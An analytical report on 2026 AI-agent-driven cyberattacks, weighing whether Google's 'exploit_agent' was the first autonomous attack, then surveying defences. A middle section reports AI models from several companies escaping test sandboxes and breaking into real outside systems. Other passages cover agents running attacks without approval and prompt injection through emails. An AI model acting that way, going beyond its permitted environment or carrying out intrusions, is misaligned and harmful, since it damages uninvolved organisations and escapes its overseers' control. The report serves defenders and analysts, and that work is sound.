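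Criminals were trying to automate attacks with AI before Google's report. In early 2026 Cisco Talos discovered a Chinese-speaking group, which it calls UAT-10147, that broke into web servers to steal data and manipulate search results. The group had a list of about 170,000 web addresses. It used PentestGPT, a free AI framework for security testing, to scan servers and try suitable exploits, and broke into at least one website this way. The group also used AI to write scripts and a guide to one of its attacks. The guide included notes from a real intrusion.

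Cisco's researchers described this as a move towards "semi-autonomous" attacks, and the details support calling them only partly autonomous. The group relied heavily on flaws that were already public. Somebody had split the list of addresses into 17 files to make scanning more manageable, and the attackers sometimes installed malware by hand.

#### An agent that took over after the break-in

On 10 May the security company Sysdig observed an intrusion in which an AI agent carried out the steps after the initial break-in. The attacker got in through a recently disclosed flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. The agent then took two cloud credentials, used them to get the key to another server, and copied a complete internal database. The copying took less than two minutes, and the whole attack less than an hour.

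Sysdig reported that the agent chose its actions as it went instead of following a prepared script. An ordinary script can also copy a database in two minutes, so the speed alone would not have shown this. The company called the intrusion the first driven by an AI agent that it had captured, a narrower claim than being the first ever. It attributed only the work after the break-in to the agent, and The Hacker News (2026) likewise reported that an unknown attacker used the agent once inside.

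Sysdig documented the theft in detail but left open how much AI contributed to the break-in, which makes its case almost the reverse of exploit_agent.

#### Google's earlier firsts

A day after that intrusion, Google published the May edition of its AI Threat Tracker, which described a zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed criminals had built with AI. The published evidence of AI's role was the style of the code, though SiliconANGLE later called the exploit the first confirmed case of its kind. According to Information Age, AI helped search for the flaw and generated the exploit. Neither publication reports that AI chose victims or ran an attack, so the case was a first only in the use of AI to make an exploit.

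Google had announced an even earlier AI first in November 2025, when its Threat Intelligence Group reported finding the first malicious programs that call on a language model while running, for example to write new scripts or disguise their own code. Google has now announced three AI firsts in about a year. They don't contradict each other, because the first concerned malicious software, the second an exploit and the third an automated system for finding and exploiting flaws. But they show how easily a company can claim a first by defining the category narrowly enough.

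### The attacks of summer 2026

By late July Sysdig had announced another first, this one much closer to the attack Google reported. It named the attacker JADEPUFFER and called the attack the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for its return. Sysdig said a language model drove the operation "end-to-end", from the first break-in to the extortion.

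The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Langflow had failed to check who was making a request. The agent used the flaw to run its own code, then moved to a second server and encrypted the database there. When it failed to create an administrator's account, it worked out what was wrong and had a working fix 31 seconds later, according to SC Media. The International AI Safety Report had listed failing to recover from simple errors as a weakness of AI agents months earlier.

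Sysdig defines an attacker of this kind as an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent, which doesn't rule out a person behind JADEPUFFER. Sysdig also calls the database server "the intended target", which suggests that somebody chose it in advance. Somebody probably chose exploit_agent's French websites in advance too, so a human choice of target shouldn't count against Sysdig's case unless it also counts against Google's.

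The clearest difference is that JADEPUFFER's agent used a flaw that had been public since 2025, whereas exploit_agent works out for itself what flaw a new patch has fixed. But JADEPUFFER's agent completed its attack, while nobody has shown that exploit_agent did anything inside a victim's network.

#### The intrusion into Taiwan's government

The strongest candidate for an earlier autonomous attack than exploit_agent ran from 1 to 4 July. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes how an operator with suspected links to China attacked the Taiwanese government in 12 waves of up to eight AI agents working in parallel. Starting from a single government website, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then spread to the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and several of the government's technology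 suppliers.

The operator had built the framework from two free AI agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Its agents looked up techniques in public databases during the attack and chose which to try. They also followed a link in the website's code to a programmers' guide to the government's shared login system, and downloaded two sample projects to search for flaws. Dream Security, which analysed the attack, described following that link as a fully autonomous decision. Nothing the agents found in the samples led to a confirmed break-in. They got in through weak passwords and mistakes in the way the servers handled logins.

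Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August, so this case has a named victim that acknowledges the intrusion, unlike exploit_agent. But the account of what the agents did comes from Dream Security's analysis of a 160-megabyte archive of the attackers' files, and Tenable points out that no second company has corroborated the link to China.

Amir Becker, Dream Security's chief strategy officer, called the level of autonomy unprecedented in an attack on a government. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, described the attack as "near-autonomous rather than completely independent" because people had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework. Tenable adopted his wording. By Surace's standard, exploit_agent was also near-autonomous.

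The security executive Trey Ford doubted the claim to a first for another reason. He said the intrusion was "not the first AI-driven government attack" but "the first one we've heard about". It may not have been the first reported either, because Anthropic had reported successful access to government agencies in 2025. Ford's general point also applies to Google's case, since attackers don't announce their work and the first attack to become public is unlikely to have been the first to happen.

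#### Unattended agents elsewhere in Asia

Less than a week after the Taiwanese intrusion, the security company Hunt.io found an attacker's server in Hong Kong whose folders were open to anyone. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) reports that the server held 585 files, including stolen passwords, exploits and records of an AI agent's activity in the ministry's network. The agent was again Hermes, and its operator had switched on the "YOLO" setting, which lets it run risky commands without a person's approval.

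In July, at least four months before Google's report, an attacker had already taken the human out of the loop by changing a setting in a free program. Running "without a human in the loop" is therefore not enough to make the attack Google reported a first. How much the agent did without approval also matters, and in the July attack it did fairly little. Five of its logs survive, and they show it searching for ways to gain wider access and listing files, including personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io and Diachenko describe the attack as "largely driven" by Hermes, but the logs cover only this exploration. The researchers could not tell how the attacker first got in, and they found no evidence that anyone had copied the files out.

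On 30 July Unit 42 published its findings on a person known online as knaithe, who probably worked alone from the Chinese city of Zhuhai. A badly configured copy of the AI agent Hermes had exposed the whole operation. According to Tenable's summary, Hermes used a DeepSeek model to search by itself for vulnerable copies of Langflow and another program, but knaithe carried out the confirmed successful attacks by hand. These included taking data from three organisations' network equipment and gaining control of 11 marimo installations.

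Tenable argues that JADEPUFFER and the operators in Taiwan and Zhuhai, who have no known connection, reached similar levels of ability because free tools gave them the same methods. That seems likely for the two that used Hermes. If unconnected attackers can build comparable systems from the same free tools within weeks of each other, being first by a few weeks says little about an attacker's skill.

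The PaperCut campaign followed in late August. Information Age reports that the attackers used language models to test known flaws, compile lists of targets and carry out the attacks. According to Riley, they gained control of one victim's whole network within minutes. Information Age doesn't explain whether AI chose which organisations to target or only collected the addresses of vulnerable servers. If it chose the targets, it made a decision that exploit_agent's operator probably didn't leave to AI.

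#### Google's statement of 8 September

Google's analysts wrote in the September edition of the company's AI Threat Tracker that they had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets, even though the Taiwanese intrusion and JADEPUFFER were already public. The closest case SiliconANGLE mentions is a group with alleged links to China that had used Gemini to design an automated testing framework. Google shut down the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the framework.

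In their statement, the analysts may have meant only attacks they had seen, in which case it doesn't apply to other companies' reports. Or they may have considered those reports and decided that the attacks were not fully autonomous. CyberInsider's narrower version of the statement, which concerns only zero-days, favours the second reading, because JADEPUFFER used an old flaw and the agents in Taiwan mostly exploited weak passwords and poor settings.

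Under the first reading, the November claim means only that exploit_agent was new to Google. The second reading makes the claim stronger, but then Google should explain why a system that works from patches qualifies when JADEPUFFER didn't. Riley and Otto don't mention either rival in their accounts.

### Break-ins by AI companies' own agents

If an autonomous attack is one in which no person chose the victim, the strongest examples of 2026 did not involve criminals. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests. Geller (2026) reports in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* that Gemini did so three times. The Wall Street Journal broke that story on 18 September, ten days after Google's analysts wrote that they knew of no fully autonomous attacks.

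Geller attributes the Gemini incidents to the same defects in the testing environment that had affected the other three companies. Tests of hacking ability are supposed to take place in a sandbox, a closed set of machines with no outside connection. Anthropic reported in September that, in four such incidents, its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company still judged their behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real.

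Suppose a school hires a firm to test its website, and the firm's agent goes outside the test and breaks into the website of the school next door. The second school has suffered a real break-in, though nobody chose it as a victim. But someone did tell the agent to hack, and nobody planned to sell what it found.

These incidents show that current models can get into real organisations without a person directing them, which makes Google's account of exploit_agent easier to believe. They also rule out the broadest version of the claim, that no AI had done this before. Google's claim was narrower because its analysts wrote about "threat actors", the industry's term for people who attack on purpose. Kelli Vanderlee used the same term in her interview, but headlines about the first AI cyberattack without human oversight left out that condition.

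### The attacks compared stage by stage

The table shows who did the work at each stage of the deliberate attacks. "Public" means the attackers used a flaw that others had already described.

| Attack | Choice of target | Finding the flaw | Writing the exploit | Break-in | Movement inside | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | People | AI | AI | AI, after approval | AI, with some approvals | AI, after approval |
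| UAT-10147, early 2026 | People | Mostly public | Existing tools and AI | Partly AI | Scripts and people | Unclear |
| Zero-day exploit, reported May 2026 | Unclear | AI helped | Probably AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Marimo intrusion, May 2026 | Unclear | Public | Unclear | Unclear | AI | AI |
| JADEPUFFER, reported by July 2026 | Probably people | Public | Unclear | AI | AI | AI encrypted the data |
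| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | People | AI | AI, from public techniques | AI | AI | AI |
| Thailand's finance ministry, July 2026 | People | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly AI | None known |
| Lone operator in Zhuhai, reported July 2026 | Probably people | AI searched for public flaws | Unclear | People | Unclear | People |
| PaperCut campaign, August 2026 | AI helped | Public | Probably AI | At least partly AI | Unclear | Unclear |
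| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Probably people | AI, from patches | AI | AI | Unclear | Unclear |

Some entries are more reliable than others. Anthropic had the records of Claude's work, and Google and the researchers who studied the Taiwan, Thailand and Zhuhai cases had the attackers' own files. For the PaperCut campaign and the zero-day exploit, analysts inferred what AI had done. Where an entry is blank or "unclear", there may also have been a great deal of automation that nobody saw. The table omits the six-hour credential theft and the ARTEX intrusions, which would add two more rows with AI in the later columns.

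The table shows no attack in which AI handled every stage. In every case where the answer is known or can reasonably be guessed, a person chose the target or probably did. The Taiwanese case comes closest, with AI handling five of the six stages, compared with three for exploit_agent. Measured by how much of the attack AI carried out, Google's case was neither the first nor the most complete.

The espionage campaign also used AI at five stages, but with human approvals. Its operators took between two and ten minutes to approve an exploit. They could have removed that step with almost no programming, but they couldn't trust Claude's reports. A year later, agents such as JADEPUFFER's could correct some of their own mistakes, and the models had become better at writing exploits that work. Attackers had also found uses for agents where a false report does little harm, such as trying one exploit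 on many websites. The published cases don't show which of these changes did more to remove people from the process.

### What Google's case was first to do

The claim holds in its narrow form. exploit_agent is the earliest publicly reported criminal system in which AI inferred a software flaw from a new patch, wrote an exploit for it and launched that exploit at real websites without anyone approving the attack. JADEPUFFER and the marimo intruder relied on flaws that others had described. People approved each break-in in the espionage campaign, and the operator in Zhuhai carried out the successful ones by hand.

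The July attack in Taiwan is difficult to reconcile with Google's claim. Google says that exploit_agent automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but the agents in Taiwan also found and exploited several badly configured login systems, which are vulnerabilities too. Google's claim holds only if discovery means finding a mistake in a program's code, or if people supervised the operation in Taiwan more closely than Dream Security's account suggests. They may have done so, since the attack came in 12 waves and someone could have read the results and adjusted the plan between waves.

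A distinction based on code is reasonable, although Google doesn't seem to have drawn it publicly. A flaw in popular software can give attackers access to many sites at once, rather than the single ministry that a weak password opens. If the school used the same software as the French websites, it would have been exposed to exploit_agent even if the attackers had never heard of it. The Taiwanese agents would have had to study the school's systems from scratch.

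Independent researchers have written much more about the earlier claims than about this one. Otto's article quotes no outside expert. In comments to Information Age, Craig Costello accepted that the system worked "without a person steering each step", but he didn't endorse the claim that it was the first. He also thought well-funded state hackers still had an "edge" in long, carefully targeted operations. Matthews makes a similarly limited claim, that the system could attack without a hacker directing each step.

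Beaumont and Easterly complained that Anthropic gave outsiders too little to check, and that complaint applies at least as strongly to Google's report. Anthropic gave the number of organisations targeted and said a handful of intrusions succeeded. Taiwan's government confirmed that it was a victim. For exploit_agent, there is no public count and no named victim. Someone who requires proof of a successful attack could therefore reasonably consider the Taiwan attack or JADEPUFFER the first autonomous attack, and Google's discovery the first known *system* of its type.

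The date of exploit_agent's first attack is unknown. If the system was already running in June, it came before the Taiwanese intrusion, even though the public learned of it three months later.

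## Defences and official warnings

Website owners need the same defences whether or not exploit_agent was the first autonomous attack. By early December, agencies in at least six countries had published advice on attacks by AI agents. They wrote mainly about ARTEX and the other free frameworks, which had more known victims than exploit_agent.

### The FBI's warnings and Google's report

The FBI published an overview of ARTEX on 13 November, just before Google's report. On 5 December, less than three weeks after the report, it published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (2026). *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI uses "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence because of an executive order from the Trump administration.

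In the December notice, the FBI wrote that hackers had been using AI agents since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. It called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as widening the November alert from one tool to the whole class. exploit_agent would belong to that class, although the FBI doesn't mention it in describing the threat. The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests.

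The timing was probably a coincidence. Google publishes its AI Threat Tracker every quarter, and by November attackers had been using ARTEX for three months, which gave the FBI its own reason to issue a warning. The clearest official link to Google comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November, recommends Google's October guide to ARTEX and similar tools, but not the report on exploit_agent. The FBI and Mandiant may still have exchanged information privately, since both investigate break-ins at American companies.

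### What other agencies had seen

CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, links the tools to breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT university entrance exam, but doesn't explain how much of each attack the agents carried out.

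Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre had just confirmed its first cases in which an AI agent helped with a break-in. Italy's agency gave more detail, describing a team of six agents. One assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while the others gathered information, mapped targets, found flaws, broke in and kept the access open. The agents used the first compromised machine to reach systems with no direct connection to the internet. They compromised large numbers of systems in parallel within hours, without human help.

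Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned of "an avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks become available cheaply. The FBI began a public campaign called Countershift. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes it as a six-step approach to making organisations more resilient.

### Where each defence interrupts an attack

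CISA's main point is that the frameworks increase the speed and number of attacks but do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. Its British counterpart titled its alert *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Most of the advice is therefore old, and much of it applies equally to attacks by people.

Google published the October guide with Mandiant and also sells a four-step approach (prepare, scan and prioritise, remediate, monitor). *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) explains this approach. CISA and the FBI recommend individual measures, and the table shows where the main ones take effect.

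| Defence | Step it interrupts | Must anyone react during the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed services | The search for a way in | No |
| Faster patching | The break-in through a known flaw | No |
| Narrow permissions | Movement from the first machine to others | No |
| Short-lived keys | Later use or sale of stolen credentials | No |
| Detection of bursts | Whatever the attacker has not yet finished | Yes, a person or a program |

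None of these defences affects exploit_agent's preparations. The system compares versions of the software without contacting the school, so the school can do nothing until the first request arrives.

#### Fewer exposed services

The FBI recommends listing everything reachable from the internet, including old systems, supplier portals and the servers behind mobile apps. Owners should then remove what they don't need and restrict administrators' pages to trusted networks. For the school, that means unplugging the forgotten library server and letting staff manage the website only from inside the building. But the homework form has to stay public, and exploit_agent attacks that kind of page.

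Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, goes further and argues for "defensive minimalism", which means keeping only what people need to do their jobs. According to Zorz's (2026) summary of his reasoning in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else mostly faced crude automatic scans. Agents can now study an unimportant organisation's home-made programs and even archived copies of its website, so a school is no longer protected by having software too obscure for criminals to bother with.

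#### Faster patching

Most organisations patch slowly even when they know attackers are using a flaw. Ramsey and Chakravarty cite Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations, which had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days. By the earlier exposure calculation, almost every machine patched at that pace would still be vulnerable to an exploit that arrived within a day.

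The FBI advises owners who can't fix everything at once to start with weaknesses that lie on a path to something important, instead of working down a list sorted by severity. The teacher's saved password on the library server might get a low severity score, but it leads to the marks. A "critical" flaw on the machine that controls the lobby's display screen could wait. CISA suggests that owners consider taking a machine off the network if they can't patch it promptly.

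#### Narrow permissions

The damage from a break-in depends on what the first compromised account is allowed to do. CISA recommends giving each account only the access its job requires and dividing networks into separate parts. For example, if the account used by a school's homework form can only store documents, an intruder who takes it over can't use it to change marks.

The FBI applies the same principle to an organisation's own AI. Attackers can hide instructions in an email or invoice that an AI tool later reads, so a tool that reads outside material should not be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval. For example, a school could let an AI assistant summarise parents' emails but give it no access to pupils' marks.

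#### Protected keys

Programs often hold access keys that never expire. The FBI wants organisations to replace these with short-lived keys that each permit only a particular task. This would hurt the bulk theft and resale of keys, because a key that lasts an hour is almost worthless to a criminal who buys it the following week. It helps less against an AI agent already inside the network, since an hour is plenty of time for the agent to use a key it has just found. The FBI lists the use of newly discovered credentials as typical of AI agents.

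#### Detection of bursts

Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour, an average of one every 13 seconds. A person could keep up that pace for a few minutes but hardly for an hour. An alarm that goes off only at several commands a second might miss this activity, so defenders need to monitor activity over longer periods as well as in short bursts. CISA also advises looking for security tools that have stopped working and for unusual outgoing traffic.

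Attackers can easily change some of the other signs. The FBI notes that ARTEX may include the word "artex" in the label it sends to a server, but attackers can replace this with a harmless-looking label such as "security-scan". The FBI also published 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks. It told organisations to check the addresses before blocking any, because cloud companies may since have reassigned them to innocent customers.

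Decoys are harder to avoid. The security company Tracebit sells "canaries", fake keys and resources that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a canary, most of them within five minutes. This is one of the few measured effects of any defence against these tools, though Tracebit was testing its own product on its own set-up. The true rate could also be slightly below 100%. If ARTEX avoided the canaries in 5% of runs on average, Tracebit would still see 59 hits out of 59 about one time in 20 (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05).

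Ordinary security software also stopped ARTEX in at least one intrusion. But the FBI found the agents making a list of Windows machines that lacked one company's protection. Leaving a few old computers unprotected is now riskier because an agent will check all of them.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

In mid-November an outage hit the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for America and advises others on computer security. The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If so, following the standard advice to patch quickly disrupted the NSA's work.

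Other outages that week affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic. Some people suspected an attack, but there was no evidence for this. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the outages to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

A patch that fixes a flaw perfectly can still cause an outage. The school's timetable program might depend on the old way of storing marks and stop working after the update. Testing the update on a copy of the website first would probably reveal the problem, but testing takes time and is easy to skip in a hurry. Some owners accept a planned interruption instead. The Canadian government, which had discovered activity by AI agents, announced that it might temporarily take public web pages and services offline while it installed patches.

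This example uses invented numbers to show when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose one update in 200 breaks the school's website, at a cost of $1,000. If the school waits a day, other owners will have discovered the fault and the school can avoid it, which saves an average of $5 per update. If a break-in would cost $20,000, the school should wait only if the chance of a break-in during that day is below 5/20,000, or one in 4,000.

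Waiting may be acceptable for an average patch. Attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. If each exploited flaw led to attacks on one in ten vulnerable schools on the first day, a school's chance of being hit that day through any given flaw would be about one in 4,310. But a flaw that lets strangers run programs through a popular homework form is far from average. If its chance of exploitation were one in ten, the risk of waiting would be one in 100, which is 40 times too high. This supports CISA's advice to prioritise the highest-risk flaws over rushing to patch everything equally fast.

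#### Automatic patches

The best argument for automatic patching is that many small organisations have nobody to do it by hand. WordPress has installed its own security updates automatically since 2013, so a chemistry teacher who looks after a website doesn't need to know about them. Add-ons such as Spectra generally update automatically only if the site's owner has switched that on. Automatic updates occasionally break a page, but they are worth it for a school that would otherwise take weeks to install an update.

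The risks are greater when one supplier updates millions of machines at once. In July 2024 CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its security software and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. An attacker who gains control of the update system can do more damage. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

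Suppliers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to 1% of customers first and waiting a few hours before sending it to the rest. That would have helped with CrowdStrike's crash, which was immediately obvious, but not with SolarWinds' update, which worked normally while it let spies in. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* recommends accelerating low-risk patches and keeping close human oversight of high-risk changes. But systems that are risky to patch are often also risky to leave unpatched. For example, a mistake in a firewall's update can cut off a whole company, but firewalls are also among the machines attackers most want to exploit.

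### Whether people are too slow to respond

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) argues that organisations "must move at the speed of the adversary". Ramsey and Chakravarty invite customers to "fight AI with AI", and both recommendations come from a company that sells tools for faster defence.

Google is nevertheless largely right about the response to an attack in progress. Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline may take an hour. If the attackers in ARTEX's fifteen-minute intrusion had touched a canary after five minutes, the defenders would have had ten minutes left. A program could respond in that time, but a person who had to wake a manager first could not.

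The FBI, which has no commercial interest in the matter, also recommends that organisations revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. CISA is slightly more cautious and wants organisations to choose in advance who may act and to test the approved actions before an emergency. In both cases people still decide what should happen, but they do so before an attack.

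Automatic containment can lock out the wrong people after a false alarm. An attacker might cause one deliberately, for example by imitating a break-in through teachers' accounts on the morning of an exam. The school could reduce this risk by letting the program block one account or machine by itself but requiring a person to shut down the whole website.

Google's claim is much weaker when applied to defence in general. Four of the five measures in the table work without anyone reacting to an attack. If the school unplugged a server last month, neither a person nor a thousand AI agents can break into it now. None of the actions in CISA's alert requires an AI product.

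#### Google's product and its rivals

Google was already selling AI Threat Defense in June, five months before the short post that promoted it alongside the warning, so the product was not a response to exploit_agent. But selling it gave Google a reason to give the case prominence.

Google's figures for the products involved are impressive but hard to assess. Ramsey and Chakravarty write that one of Google's agents had investigated more than five million alerts, and that it did in 60 seconds what typically took a person 30 minutes. They give no error rate, and a fast wrong answer could leave an intruder in place. They also promise a 70% reduction in "breach risks and costs" but don't explain how it was measured.

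In a less flattering but more informative test, Google had an agent check its defences against a simulated version of a recent attack on users of Axios, a programming library. The defences detected the middle of the attack but missed the initial entry and the final connection back to the attackers. Google's engineers then wrote rules to close the gaps. Missing two of several stages isn't necessarily a disaster, since one alarm can be enough to stop an intruder. But the result suggests that such products need people to find what they miss, and Google itself leaves high-impact actions under analysts' control.

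Microsoft, like Google, has paired a warning with a product. Four days after Microsoft's guidance on ARTEX, *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presented a system that turns an article about a threat into checks, alarms and a list of fixes.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University used mathematical models to examine whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. They found that better tools for discovering flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit-writing was more useful to attackers than automatic patch-writing was to defenders. But tools for installing patches faster could matter more than either. These results came from models rather than measurements, and they were published before AI agents could do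 much of this work.

Later results fit their last point well. In a newer DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, the finalists' AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Machines can therefore write many patches quickly and cheaply. Most of the 43 days in Verizon's study are probably spent noticing, testing and installing patches. Attackers have no equivalent delay, because they don't have to keep the victim's website running.

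AI has also made it easier to obtain attack tools than to withdraw them. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed control pages for ARTEX, 90% of which first appeared after its developer removed the software from GitHub. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a machine that changed its address could be counted more than once.

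People who have the software still need to learn to use it well. Ian Gray, of the security company Flashpoint, told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run such frameworks. He is watching for services that would run the attacks for paying customers, who would then not need those skills themselves.

AI probably now gives attackers the advantage over organisations that take weeks to install a patch, as most of those Verizon studied do. Defenders do better where one company can update every customer's copy of the software within hours, or where a few decoys and an automatic response protect the data from intruders.

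Software makers have a further advantage because they can use AI to search a program for flaws before releasing it. If the makers of the school's software had found the mistake in the homework form before release, thousands of websites would not have run a vulnerable version, and exploit_agent would have had no patch to read. Checking new programs does not protect those already in use, and developers will be patching their remaining flaws for years.
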